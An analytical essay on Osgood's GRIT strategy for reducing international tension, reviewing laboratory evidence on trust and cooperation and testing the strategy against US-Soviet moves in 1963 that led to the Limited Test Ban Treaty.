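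The correlation between expecting cooperation and cooperating was 0.58, which is high for social psychology. If half of a large group expected their partner to cooperate and half of the whole group cooperated, this correlation would mean that about 79% of those who expected cooperation cooperated, compared with 21% of the rest. Results from individual studies ranged from almost no relation to a nearly perfect one. A general tendency to trust other people had only a small to moderate relation with cooperation. This difference supports the case for GRIT, because an initiative might change what a rival expects of a particular opponent but will hardly make the rival more trusting in general.

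Balliet and Van Lange were mainly interested in whether trust matters more when interests conflict sharply. They measured the conflict with an index that Rapoport had proposed in 1967. It divides the gain from moving from joint defection to joint cooperation by the gap between the best and worst payoffs in the game:

(joint cooperation − joint defection) / (defecting alone − cooperating alone)

An index near 0 means severe conflict and an index near 1 means very little. For the arms race with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the index is (3 − 1)/(5 − 0), or 0.4, slightly below the average of 0.45 for the prisoner's dilemmas they collected. If falling tension reduced the payoff for building alone from 5 to 4, the index would rise to 0.5.

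Trust and cooperation are more strongly related in games with sharper conflict. People generally cooperate less in these games and expect less cooperation from others, but those who expect it are much more likely to cooperate than those who don't. Osgood designed GRIT for a severe conflict, so this finding supports his decision to work on trust first.

However, the relation was weaker in games between groups than in games between individuals. One explanation is that groups concentrate on competing, so trust affects their behaviour less. Only 20 of the results came from games between groups, but these games most resemble relations between states. So even an initiative that convinced the other government might change that government's behaviour less than the experiments with individuals suggest.

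The meta-analysis also cannot show that trust causes cooperation. In many of the studies, people reported what they had expected of the other player only after making their own choice. Someone who has just defected has a motive to say they expected the other player to defect too. Most of the studies measured trust in the first round, before the partner had done anything, whereas Osgood claimed that a partner's conduct can build trust over time. Balliet and Van Lange also left out games in which one player moves first, as the initiator does in Osgood's strategy.

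The strength of the relation differed between countries, but not in a way that would have worried Osgood. In one experiment run in several countries, the correlation was 0.57 in Russia and 0.51 in the United States.

### Which rules the experiments support

Most of the experiments tested several of Osgood's rules together, so their success or failure cannot be attributed to any single rule. The table gives a rough assessment of each rule.

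| Osgood's rule | Laboratory evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Keep nuclear retaliation | Untested |
| 2. Keep a conventional response | Some support: equal retaliation made later promises more effective, but only at first |
| 3. Match the risk to the response | Partly tested: the successful GRIT partner retaliated when exploited, but its steps could not grow |
| 4. Vary the type and place of the steps | Untested |
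| 5. Show a sincere intent to reduce tension | Supported, together with rule 6 |
| 6. Announce each step in advance | Supported, together with rule 5 |
| 7. Invite an answer without specifying it | Some support: a GRIT announcement did better than a conditional offer |
| 8. Carry out what was announced | Supported: a partner that made honest announcements did better than a deceitful one |
| 9. Continue without an answer | Doubtful: partners that never retaliated seem to have lost influence |
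| 10. Make steps easy to verify | Untested as a rule for the initiator, because the subjects could see every choice anyway |

The experimental evidence is strongest for GRIT's rules about communication and much weaker for the rules that protect the initiator. The experiments also did not test the combination of growing steps and growing temptation that worried Wheeler, because a subject who betrayed a GRIT partner in round 25 gained no more than one who did so in round 2.

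### From students to governments

A government can reasonably demand much better evidence than a student in an experiment would before taking the same chance, because a government that misjudges its rival may not recover, while the student always gets to play the next round. This difference matters more than the fact that the students had only points at stake, since larger stakes alone need not change the incentives.

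The partner's sincerity is a bigger problem. The experimenters programmed the GRIT partner to do what it announced, and subjects could confirm this within moments by looking at its next choice. After twenty rounds they had seen twenty announcements tested. A government taking one step every two months would need more than three years to build the same record, and each step would be open to dispute. The experiments therefore show that people respond to an honest partner once they have had many chances to check. They provide much less evidence about whether a rival could tell an honest government from dishonest ones imitating it, the problem that Kydd's model addresses.

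The experiments also left out domestic politics. No subject had to defend a cooperative choice to a legislature or to missile manufacturers. Most also had no history of hostility towards the other player, which in Osgood's account produces the enemy image. These omissions made the laboratory too easy a test, but it may also have been too hard because the experimenters imposed prisoner's dilemma payoffs on everyone. If both superpowers really preferred joint restraint to getting ahead, they were in an assurance game, and an initiative would have been more likely to succeed between them than between two students who always gained by defecting.

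Patchen (1987), in *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary*, reviewed laboratory experiments, computer simulations and studies of relations between nations. In both the laboratory and the international studies, he found that a policy of general reciprocity usually won an adversary's cooperation if the side using it also took unilateral initiatives to break out of mutual competition.

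Patchen gives initiatives a smaller role than Osgood did. A state normally responds in kind, and makes a concession of its own when the two sides are stuck. This approach fits the experiments better than a long series of unanswered steps.

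## American and Soviet moves from June to November 1963

The gestures that Etzioni interpreted as an experiment began with a speech by Kennedy in June 1963. Many concerned nuclear testing, which the two governments had already halted once without a treaty.

### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its nuclear tests. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes the political pressure this put on Washington. President Eisenhower first wanted to know whether a ban could be verified, so American, British and Soviet scientists met in Geneva that summer to study the question. On 22 August, the day after they finished, he offered to stop testing for a year if the other two countries did the same. All three held a last round of tests in September and October, then stopped and began negotiating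 a permanent ban.

The moratorium rested on declarations, which either side could withdraw. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower said that the United States was free to resume testing, although it did not. Khrushchev replied a few days later that the Soviet Union would not test unless the West did, according to Jacobson and Stein's history of the negotiations, *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (1966), which draws on interviews with many participants.

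The Soviet Union broke this promise on 1 September 1961, during the crisis over Berlin. It blamed French tests and the tension over Germany. Experts thought the new tests must have taken at least six months to prepare, and probably a year or more, so the Soviet Union was preparing them while its diplomats were negotiating in Geneva. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, immediately proposed a ban on atmospheric tests without inspection, and Khrushchev rejected it. The United States resumed underground tests on 15 September and atmospheric tests the following April. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

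Because of this experience, Western delegates rejected a Soviet offer in August 1962 to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The offer required both sides to stop testing underground as well while they negotiated, and the delegates would not agree to another moratorium that nobody could police (Clemens and Griffiths, 1965, *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament*).

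### The dispute over inspections

A country could detect most atmospheric tests from outside the other's territory, but an underground explosion could look like an earthquake on a seismograph. The Geneva scientists had concluded that 170 control posts could detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. New data then convinced American officials that the problem was much harder. They had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, but according to Burr and Montford, the work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years. In the meantime, the United States wanted to send about 20 inspection teams a year to the sites of suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union.

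The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made Kennedy and Khrushchev keener to reach an agreement. On 19 December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that the time had come "to put an end once and for all to nuclear tests" (American University, *JFK's AU Speech*, 2013). He offered two or three inspections a year. The United States had by then lowered its demand to between eight and ten, and in February it went down to seven.

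Khrushchev believed the Americans had already accepted his number of inspections. He said the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four would be enough. Dean denied it and said he had mentioned only eight to ten. Soviet delegates also said that Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had encouraged a Soviet scientist to expect agreement on two or three, and Western delegates never denied this. Khrushchev later said he felt betrayed. He had told his colleagues that one concession would be enough, and he could not ask them for another.

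The two sides also disagreed about what to settle first. Soviet negotiators refused to discuss how inspections would work until the West accepted their quota, while American negotiators would not agree to a quota until they knew how the inspections would work. Kennedy also faced opposition at home. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, thought that even seven inspections would not deter cheating. In May a senator's staff counted at most 57 votes for a complete ban, ten short of the two-thirds majority needed for a treaty.

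A brief unilateral pause had already failed during this stalemate. Kennedy postponed underground tests in Nevada on 26 January 1963 while diplomats discussed inspections in New York. The talks collapsed five days later, and the United States tested again on 8 February.

Several developments that people later linked to Kennedy's speech also began that spring. On 5 April the Soviet Union said it was ready to consider an American proposal for a direct line between the two governments. In late April Kennedy and Macmillan offered to send senior representatives to Moscow, and on 8 June Khrushchev agreed to talks. On 27 May, 34 senators sponsored a resolution to offer the Soviet Union a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere and the oceans. If Moscow refused, the United States would pledge not to test there as long as the Soviet Union also abstained. Kennedy made much the same pledge about the atmosphere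 two weeks later.

### The moves in order

The table lists the main moves of 1963. "Military cost" means what each step took away from a country's forces or weapons programmes.

| Date | Who | Move | Military cost | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June | United States | Kennedy's speech and conditional halt to atmospheric tests | Small at first | Soviet praise, and no Soviet atmospheric tests |
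| June | Soviet Union | Publication of the speech; end of jamming of Western radio | None | No specific answer |
| 14 June | Soviet Union | Khrushchev's interview and, in Etzioni's account, a halt to bomber production | Small | No specific answer |
| 20 June | Both | Hotline agreement | None | Joint step |
| 2 July | Soviet Union | Offer of a ban that would allow underground tests | Moderate, because the United States could keep testing underground | Western acceptance of the idea the next day |
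| 5 August | Both, with Britain | Signature of the Limited Test Ban Treaty | Moderate: an end to atmospheric tests | Joint step |
| 20 September | United States | Proposal for a joint expedition to the moon | None | No agreement |
| 9 October | United States | Approval of wheat sales to the Soviet Union | None | Soviet purchases the following year |
| 17 October | Both, at the United Nations | Resolution against nuclear weapons in orbit | Small, because neither had put any there | Joint step |

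### The speech and its conditional halt

On 10 June, in a speech to graduating students at American University in Washington, Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their attitudes towards peace, the Soviet Union and the Cold War. He praised Russian achievements, recalled that the Soviet Union had lost at least 20 million people in the Second World War, and warned against seeing only "a distorted and desperate view of the other side". He also called communism "profoundly repugnant" and blamed most of the world's tension on the Communist drive to impose its system on others.

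In his address of June 10, 1963, Kennedy announced that talks aimed at a comprehensive test ban would soon begin in Moscow, and that the United States would not test in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so". He added that the pledge not to test was no substitute for a treaty.

Some later accounts overstate the scope of Kennedy's pledge. In *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers* (2023), Matthew Bunn writes that Kennedy stopped American nuclear testing until the two sides could reach a treaty. The pledge covered only atmospheric tests, as Bunn had written in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013). Some officials had suggested also suspending underground tests for a limited time, but Kennedy rejected the idea.

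There is little sign that Kennedy gave up any tests the United States was about to carry out. Neither superpower was known to have tested in the atmosphere since December. Jacobson and Stein, who followed American test plans closely, mention no atmospheric series that he cancelled to make the pledge. On 8 May the government had announced three small explosions in Nevada, but it called them off five days later, four weeks before the speech.

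Kennedy did give up an option his military advisers valued when he pledged not to be the first to resume atmospheric tests. In April the Joint Chiefs had argued that the United States could keep its lead in all areas of nuclear weapons technology only by testing "in all environments". But the pledge was easy to reverse. It held only as long as "other states" did not test in the atmosphere, so a French or Chinese test would have released him from it just as a Soviet one would.

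### The Soviet reply

The Soviet government printed the full speech in *Pravda* and *Izvestia*, its two main newspapers. It also let citizens hear a rebroadcast without jamming any of it, and soon stopped jamming the Voice of America and the BBC altogether. Jacobson and Stein point out that the jamming had begun to ease in May, so the speech may have sped up a change already under way.

Khrushchev gave his first public response in a *Pravda* interview on 14 June. He said that the speech had made a favourable impression, but that the Soviet Union would not allow any inspections on its territory. This withdrew the offer he had made in December and left no realistic chance of the comprehensive ban Kennedy had just called for.

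Etzioni also wrote in his 1967 article that Khrushchev announced in mid-June that the Soviet Union would stop producing strategic bombers. Jacobson and Stein describe the interview without mentioning bombers, so this move is less certain than the others. If Khrushchev did make the announcement, he gave up little, because he had told the Soviet parliament in January 1960 that missiles were replacing military aircraft and that bomber production was already falling and might stop.

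Khrushchev praised Kennedy's speech much more warmly in private. *328. Editorial Note*, from the State Department's Office of the Historian, reports that on 26 July he told the American negotiator Averell Harriman it was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt. The two sides had initialled a treaty by then, which may have influenced his view. But Jacobson and Stein cite a report that he had said nearly the same thing to Harold Wilson, the leader of the British Labour Party, who was visiting Moscow when Kennedy spoke.

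American and Soviet diplomats signed the hotline agreement on 20 June. The two governments had struggled to communicate quickly during the Cuban crisis, and a direct line would reduce the risk of a misunderstanding in a future crisis. The agreement came ten days after the speech, but the United States had proposed it the previous December and technical talks had begun in April.

Khrushchev made a more important move in East Berlin on 2 July, when he said that the Soviet Union would sign a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. For the first time, he did not also ask for a moratorium on underground tests. He claimed to have made the same offer before, but Jacobson and Stein found no evidence of this in the negotiating record. The West had proposed partial bans in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and Moscow had rejected them.

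Moscow had a military reason for its earlier refusals. Goodby, who worked on the test-ban talks, recalls in *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63* that Soviet officials thought the United States and Britain would have a technical advantage in underground testing. When Khrushchev accepted a partial ban, he left his rivals free to use that advantage but kept inspectors out of his country. The next day, Macmillan and officials in Washington said they could accept such a treaty.

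### Negotiating the treaty

The talks opened in Moscow on 15 July. Harriman and the British negotiator, Lord Hailsham, tried to revive the comprehensive ban, but the Soviet side would not discuss it. The Americans had brought a seismologist to talk about detecting underground tests, but the Soviets said all their own seismologists were out of town or busy. After a few days the Western delegates gave up on the comprehensive ban, and the negotiators turned to a partial one, using a draft the West had presented in August 1962.

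Both sides made concessions. Khrushchev wanted a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, but he settled for a promise to consult the allies about it. According to the Office of the Historian's *338. Editorial Note*, Harriman had concluded during the talks that Khrushchev would sign without the pact. The Soviets also stopped insisting that France join from the start. The Western side gave up an exception for peaceful nuclear explosions, which the American Atomic Energy Commission had wanted for engineering projects such as excavation.

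The Limited Test Ban Treaty forbids its members to carry out any nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water, or to help anyone else do so. It allows underground explosions as long as they do not spread radioactive debris beyond the borders of the country conducting them. The treaty has no time limit, but a member can withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty have endangered its supreme interests. The treaty created no inspectorate because each side trusted its own instruments to detect explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

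The negotiators initialled the treaty text on 25 July, and the three foreign ministers signed it on 5 August. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, and the Soviet leadership ratified it the next day. Burr and Montford date Kennedy's final signature to 5 October, but Jacobson and Stein give 7 October, as does the caption on a photograph of the signing published by the Council on Foreign Relations. The treaty took effect later that week.

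### What testing continued

Kennedy won the Senate's approval partly by promising to keep testing. In a letter of 11 September, he assured its leaders that the United States would pursue underground tests vigorously, maintain its weapons laboratories, and stay ready to test in the atmosphere if the Soviet Union broke the treaty. The Joint Chiefs had made their support conditional on such safeguards. They thought the treaty's military disadvantages were "not so serious as to render it unacceptable".

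The Atomic Energy Commission set off an underground nuclear explosion in Nevada on 12 August, the day the Senate hearings on the treaty opened, and two more on 13 September, during the floor debate. By the usual counts, the United States carried out roughly 700 underground tests between the treaty and its last test in 1992, and the Soviet Union carried out nearly 500 before it stopped in 1990. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty helped the superpowers develop new weapons by making underground testing routine.

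The treaty did impose some limits. Edward Teller, the physicist who led the scientific opposition to it, argued that only atmospheric tests could show how nuclear explosions would affect American missiles and defences. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain never tested in the atmosphere again, and the fallout from their tests ended. More than 100 other countries had signed by the end of the year, but France and China refused. China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, was in the atmosphere.

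### The autumn and the slowdown

The autumn measures had less to do with existing weapons. On 19 September Gromyko told the United Nations that his government was ready to agree on keeping nuclear weapons out of orbit. Speaking there the next day, Kennedy welcomed the idea and suggested that the two countries go to the moon together. The moon proposal came to nothing, but on 17 October the General Assembly called on all states not to put weapons of mass destruction in orbit. Bunn describes this as agreement on the Outer Space Treaty, but the resolution was not legally binding and the treaty came in 1967.

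On 9 October Kennedy allowed American dealers to sell about $250 million worth of wheat to the Soviet Union. The Soviet harvest had been poor and the United States had a surplus, so both countries had economic reasons for the deal. The sale was still politically awkward for Kennedy because many Americans objected to feeding an enemy.

Relations were already becoming more difficult. In October and again in early November, Soviet troops held up Western military convoys on the road to West Berlin. On 31 October, Soviet police arrested Frederick Barghoorn, a Yale professor visiting Moscow, as a spy. They released him in mid-November after Kennedy personally protested. According to Clemens and Griffiths, Soviet propaganda began to stiffen in October.

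Progress towards a complete test ban stopped too. In November the General Assembly asked the disarmament negotiators in Geneva to keep working on one. Both superpowers had resisted more specific instructions, apparently because neither wanted to reopen the argument over inspections. On 22 November an assassin killed Kennedy in Dallas.

A few reciprocal steps followed under Kennedy's successor, Lyndon Johnson. Bunn lists cuts in military spending and small troop withdrawals from central Europe. In April 1964 Johnson and Khrushchev each announced plans to produce less fissile material, the enriched uranium and plutonium used in nuclear weapons. Neither government signed an agreement or let the other inspect its plants, but they had consulted informally beforehand. Khrushchev called this approach "a policy of reciprocal example".

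## Did the 1963 thaw test the theory?

Etzioni was arguing for small unilateral steps, an approach he called gradualism, before Kennedy took any. In a talk at Harvard in February 1962, which The Harvard Crimson reported in *'Gradualist' Stresses Synchronized Peace*, he described it as neither an arms race nor a surrender. His approach was broader than Osgood's. He wanted to address the Cold War and the arms race at the same time, and he thought peace also depended on foreign aid that would let whole groups of countries begin rapid economic growth together.

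Gradualism would start with limited gestures that demanded nothing in return, to establish some communication and trust. A freeze on new weapons would follow, and Etzioni hoped the two sides would eventually abolish them. He called this a "maximum gain, minimum regret" strategy. He also expected ideological hostility to fade as the two sides found more in common, roughly the expectation Horowitz attacked.

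### Etzioni's hypothesis

In "The Kennedy Experiment", Etzioni turned this approach into a hypothesis about events. When tension is high, governments distrust each other's proposals too much to negotiate successfully. If one side makes symbolic gestures and the other reciprocates, tension falls and the two can reach agreements they could not have reached before.

In Etzioni's view, a gesture can work without weakening the side that makes it, because it is aimed at fear and suspicion rather than the military balance. Kydd's theory of costly signals implies nearly the opposite. Most of the steps in 1963 did little to weaken either side's forces. If they caused the thaw, the episode is evidence for Etzioni's view and against relying on Kydd's alone.

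Etzioni paired Kennedy's speech and halt to atmospheric tests with Moscow's decisions to print the speech, stop jamming Western radio and, in his account, stop building strategic bombers. He found another pair at the United Nations. The Soviet Union dropped its objection to sending UN observers to Yemen during its civil war, and the United States, which had opposed full status for the Hungarian delegation since 1956, stopped doing so.

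The Yemen and Hungary steps were unrelated to each other and to nuclear weapons. Osgood could still have counted them as reciprocation, because he left the form of the response open. But this also makes responses easy to find in hindsight, because two large governments do many things in five months, and someone who knows that relations improved can pair up the friendly ones. It would have been safer to decide beforehand what counted as a response and how soon it had to come.

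Etzioni could also have counted friendly steps in the months before the speech. Bloomfield, Clemens and Griffiths (1965), in *Soviet Interests in Arms Control and Disarmament*, mention an agreement on satellite cooperation in March, Soviet acceptance of the hotline proposal in April, and an agreement on peaceful uses of atomic energy in May. However, they also found that Soviet propaganda about the West was hostile in March and April and milder from June to October, which fits Etzioni's account better.

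Etzioni thought events had happened in the order his hypothesis required. The gestures came first, the mood improved, and the two governments then signed a treaty after five years of failed negotiations. He also noted the dangers critics had warned about did not occur. But he saw the episode as only a partial test, since most of the steps were symbolic and the two governments never tried large cuts to their forces.

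### Did tension fall?

Newspaper coverage provides some evidence about the mood on the American side. Strickland (1968), in *Content Analysis*, examined how The New York Times covered Berlin, the Vienna summit, the Cuban crisis and the test ban between 1961 and 1963. He chose the newspaper because it reflected and influenced the opinions of people close to government. His team analysed about 20,000 items of data from editorials and news stories, looking for qualities such as trust, cooperation and good intentions.

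The newspaper's portrayal of Soviet intentions and cooperativeness changed with Soviet initiatives, while its portrayal of American cooperativeness hardly changed. So conciliatory acts seemed to affect how a leading newspaper portrayed a rival, as Osgood and Etzioni expected. Its writers apparently took American goodwill for granted and credited or blamed Moscow for any change in relations.

But trust did not depend much on believing the Soviet Union meant well. Even in conciliatory periods, the coverage did not present Soviet intentions as humane. Strickland called this kind of trust "power-based assurance". An American could expect Khrushchev to keep a test ban because breaking it would hurt him, while still believing his motives were bad. This is closer to Schelling's restraint without trust than to the change in the enemy image that Osgood hoped for.

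Strickland also found that interest in conciliation grew more slowly than interest in crises, and fell if a thaw lasted long. A government that takes many small steps over several years may therefore lose the public's attention before the steps achieve much.

These results come from a single American newspaper, and Strickland was still calculating how well his coders agreed. A similar study of *Pravda* would mostly have measured what the Soviet government wanted people to read. The evidence for a psychological change is therefore weakest for the Soviets, whom Kennedy was trying to influence.

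### Why the thaw stalled

Etzioni attributed the autumn slowdown mainly to Washington. In passages that Clinton St. Quarterly quotes, he wrote that the administration thought Western hopes for further agreements were too high. Allies, especially West Germany, were objecting more and more bitterly, and with an election year approaching, the administration did not seem to want further accommodations.

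The Soviet government had also begun to take initiatives of its own, which put Washington "on the spot". It would weaken the new spirit if it did not reciprocate, but could "lose control of the experiment" if it did. In July Khrushchev had proposed freezing or cutting military budgets, reducing foreign troops in both Germanies, and taking measures against surprise attack, as well as his non-aggression pact. Several of these proposals touched on the defence of West Germany, so accepting them would have worsened the quarrel with that ally. Osgood's rules protect the initiator's own forces but don't cover allies who object to the next step.

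Etzioni's explanation makes his theory hard to refute, because he could have taken a continued thaw as evidence that gestures work, and he could explain its end by saying that they worked so well that Washington became uncomfortable. But Moscow was also becoming less conciliatory. On 21 October the Soviet news agency TASS warned that NATO's talks on a shared nuclear force could obstruct further agreements. Bloomfield and colleagues connect the harder line with Khrushchev's domestic troubles after the failed harvest and with his attempt to organise other Communist parties against China.

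Kennedy may not have wanted to stop, either. The historian Peter Kuznick, in American University's *Norman Cousins* (2023), writes that Kennedy told friends he would conclude another arms control agreement and then visit the Soviet Union. Matthew Bunn, writing for the Belfer Center, argues that Etzioni overlooked the reciprocal steps under Johnson. If Bunn is right, Etzioni was explaining the end of a thaw that had only slowed.

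### Was it planned?

Bunn also writes that Kennedy was familiar with *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, but the known evidence is thin. Bidgood found the book listed twice in a guide to Kennedy's papers. One entry gives just the title and author, and the other describes a copy "sent by Harvey Sanford, Ann Arbor Michigan". Sanford may simply have been a member of the public who admired the book. The entries show that it reached the White House, but not that Kennedy opened it. Osgood joined a government advisory board only in 1964, so that role does not help explain what Kennedy did.

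The evidence on the other side is also weak, but it is more specific. Clinton St. Quarterly reported in 1987 that McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, had not heard of GRIT until quite recently. He also said that Kennedy had no initiatives in mind beyond the speech at American University. The magazine did not say where Bundy made these remarks. He was recalling events from more than twenty years earlier, and he could have been wrong about what Kennedy had read.

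The record of how the speech was written fits Bundy's recollection. Norman Cousins, the editor of the *Saturday Review* and a campaigner against nuclear weapons, submitted a sixteen-page draft on 1 June. Kennedy's speechwriter Theodore Sorensen and a few close advisers worked from it, and according to Kuznick, the State Department, the CIA and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had no part in the writing. If Kennedy had been planning a series of steps in weapons, trade and space, he would probably have had to involve more of the government.

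Kennedy's motives were also mixed. In The New York Review of Books (1970), I. F. Stone cited Sorensen's memoir, in which Sorensen wrote that Kennedy particularly valued a letter from Cousins suggesting a peaceful posture ahead of a Soviet Central Committee meeting. If the Soviets attacked American policy anyway, their attacks might at least "sound hollow and hypocritical" outside the Communist world. Stone concluded that Kennedy saw the speech partly as propaganda.

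*An Analysis of the Cold War Mentality* (1961), an article arguing for GRIT, offers a standard for judging Kennedy's moves. It says both superpowers had already made tentative unilateral gestures, but most came to nothing. The two governments had used them largely as ammunition in the Cold War, without announcing them in advance, spelling out how the other side could reciprocate or continuing them as part of a consistent policy. Kennedy did better in some ways. He explained his halt to atmospheric tests as part of a search for peace and made clear how the Soviet Union could match it. But if Bundy was right, there was no plan to continue the steps or make them larger.

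GRIT is mainly a claim about how rivals respond, so it could be true of governments that have never heard of it. But without a plan behind it, the 1963 thaw provides little evidence about GRIT's most distinctive parts, its rules on growing steps and persistence. *Clinton St. Quarterly* was more hopeful, arguing that if an almost unplanned policy had achieved so much, a planned one should achieve even more. This follows only if Kennedy's gestures produced the result. If the circumstances were unusually favourable, better planning might have added very little.

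### Was it unilateral?

Kennedy's speech was a unilateral step, but he had good reason to expect a friendly response. In December 1962, at Kennedy's request, Cousins had met Khrushchev for more than three hours to persuade him that the president wanted better relations and an arms control treaty. Cousins saw Khrushchev again in April 1963 and reported that the Soviet leader was frustrated by Kennedy's tepid response so far. Kennedy asked how he could show he was sincere, and Cousins recommended a speech calling for an end to the Cold War.

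Bloomfield and colleagues report that unofficial representatives of the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were also discussing a test ban privately that spring, while Soviet diplomats in Geneva were publicly attacking the West. They cite circumstantial evidence that Khrushchev had settled on a test ban agreement before he announced his offer in Berlin on 2 July.

Kennedy may not have taken the first step. After the Cuban crisis, Khrushchev wrote to him proposing to eliminate "everything in our relations capable of generating a new crisis". He offered a non-aggression treaty, suggested disbanding all military blocs, called for an end to nuclear tests and invited counterproposals. In December he accepted a few automatic seismic stations on Soviet territory, and then two or three inspections a year. To Moscow, Kennedy's speech in June could have looked like a late answer to these offers.

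That version of events is awkward for GRIT. If Khrushchev was the initiator, he did not persist as Osgood recommended. His government broke off the talks in January when it did not get the answer it wanted, and he had withdrawn the offer of inspections by mid-June. But much of what he proposed required an agreement, unlike the unconditional initiatives Osgood described.

The best reply to the objection is that private talks do not turn a public step into a bargain. Cousins had no authority to negotiate, and there is no evidence that Khrushchev promised him that *Pravda* would print the speech or that the jamming would stop. Bidgood and Revill even recommend talking to the rival first. However, Kennedy's contacts do limit what the case can show about GRIT's chances elsewhere, because he approached a leader who had repeatedly said he wanted better relations. A government trying GRIT with a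 silent or hostile rival should expect a lower chance of success.

### Was it costly?

Etzioni acknowledged that Kennedy's halt to atmospheric tests was mainly a psychological gesture. The United States had apparently conducted about twice as many atmospheric tests as the Soviet Union, and experts thought it would need one or two years to analyze the results of its latest series. So even an American government that planned to keep competing could have announced the same halt.

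The political risks were greater. Kennedy travelled to West Germany after the speech, partly to reassure its government. According to Sorensen, Kennedy told his test-ban negotiators that he was willing to draw on the goodwill from that trip "as much as necessary, if it's worthwhile". Khrushchev took a risk by answering, because his critics could accuse him of being soft on the United States. In April 1964 he complained, "I have been criticized for praising this speech of Kennedy's."

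Kydd's theory can include such risks, since a signal can be risky for a leader without weakening the country's forces. But a political risk at home is better evidence of how much a leader wants better relations now than of what the country will do with a military advantage later. Khrushchev also gave up more by accepting a treaty that allowed underground tests than Kennedy had in his speech.

That concession is the basis of the most serious charge against the episode, that the treaty legitimised the testing it allowed. Stone wrote that "the arms race merely moved underground". By 1970 the total volume of testing had risen, and engineers had learned to do underground almost everything that scientists once thought required the atmosphere, including work on missile defences and on missiles with several separately aimed warheads.

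The administration had recommended the treaty to the Senate partly on these grounds. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara testified that limiting the Soviet Union to underground tests would "prolong the duration of our technological superiority". Stone thought that Khrushchev got nothing concrete in return and that this humiliation contributed to his fall in October 1964. Bloomfield and colleagues, however, list several Soviet gains. The treaty made it politically harder for China and West Germany to acquire nuclear weapons, held back American work on penetrating Soviet defences, and deepened the disagreements within NATO. Stone's claim is therefore too strong, although none of these gains reduced the American arsenal.

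A defender of the treaty can point out that the United States had been testing underground since September 1961, two years before the treaty took effect. Without the treaty, both countries might have tested in the atmosphere as well. Stone judged the treaty against the disarmament he wanted, which is a harder standard than having no treaty. It also removed most of the fallout, which was what much of the public had asked for.

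The charge still weakens Etzioni's hypothesis. He expected lower tension to make larger agreements possible, but the largest agreement of 1963 was compatible with more intense competition in weapons. Stone wrote seven years later, when the two governments had only just begun to negotiate limits on their strategic arms.

Moscow's reaction to the American tests fits Osgood's theory better. When the United States resumed testing underground in August, the physicist J. D. Bernal, president of the Soviet-backed World Peace Council, called the decision "an affront to humanity". Soviet authorities apparently ordered their news agencies not to publish his statement, and Soviet media did not criticise the tests until 12 October. A few months earlier, they had attacked a similar American decision as an attempt to poison the negotiations. The new restraint looks like the greater tolerance that Osgood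 expected when tension falls. But it was also a sensible tactic, because an angry Soviet response could have helped the treaty's opponents in the Senate.

### Other causes of the thaw

Independently of Kennedy's gestures, the two governments had several reasons to improve relations. In a report for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, Bloomfield and colleagues ranked the main influences on Soviet policy. They thought disagreements within the Soviet leadership mattered most, followed by the unfavourable military balance and, only slightly behind it, the economy. Political openings in the West came next, and pressure from China last. The ranking is an informed guess, since they could not interview Soviet officials and warned that their evidence was circumstantial.

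The most familiar explanation for the thaw is the Cuban missile crisis. The crisis made the danger of war vivid to both leaders, and it ended Khrushchev's attempt to improve the military balance cheaply by moving missiles nearer to the United States. He then had to choose between an expensive arms race with a richer country and an accommodation with it. Roger Hilsman, a State Department official under Kennedy, argued that the same problems had led Khrushchev first to put missiles in Cuba and then to accept a test ban.

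But the Cuban missile crisis does not explain the timing very well. The crisis ended in October 1962, and the thaw became obvious only in June 1963. In between, the Soviet Union offered concessions on inspection, and the talks then collapsed. Khrushchev had also shown interest in a test ban as early as August 1962, before the crisis.

The quarrel with China fits the events of July better. A Chinese delegation began talks in Moscow on 5 July, ten days before the test-ban negotiators met there. On 14 July the Soviet party published an open letter denouncing China's views on war and peace. As the split with China deepened, Khrushchev had less reason to avoid offending Beijing and more reason to want calmer relations with the West. But Chinese accusations also gave his opponents at home an argument against further concessions.

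The Soviet economy had been under growing strain for years. The Soviet Union spent about 40% more on defence in 1962 than in 1957. By one Western estimate, growth in civilian industrial output fell from 10.7% a year in 1954–57 to 6.7% in 1959–62. In June 1962, people rioted over food prices near Rostov. These pressures gave Khrushchev a lasting interest in spending less on the rivalry, but they don't explain as well why relations improved in June 1963 rather than six months earlier or later.

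A change in the Soviet leadership fits the timing better. Frol Kozlov, a powerful party secretary who apparently favoured heavy industry, disappeared from public life after a stroke in April 1963. Soon afterwards Khrushchev renewed his criticism of heavy-industry spending, and another senior official called for "sensible agreements" with moderate Westerners. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that Kozlov's absence may have helped Khrushchev move towards a test ban. If so, Soviet leaders were becoming more receptive about two months before Kennedy spoke.

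Fear of fallout helps explain the treaty's form. Radioactive strontium-90 from atmospheric tests had turned up in milk, and a worldwide campaign demanded that the tests stop. A ban on atmospheric tests answered that demand without requiring foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union. Stone observed that public support for further disarmament then disappeared because the remaining danger no longer threatened "baby's milk". He doubted that public opinion could have produced the treaty without Cuba and Khrushchev's political troubles.

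Most of these causes gave the leaders a motive for an agreement, but none guaranteed one. Cuba, China and the economy already gave Khrushchev reasons to compromise in January 1963, when the talks in New York failed. Each government still had to believe that the other would accept a limited deal and could defend it at home. Kennedy's speech may have helped with this.

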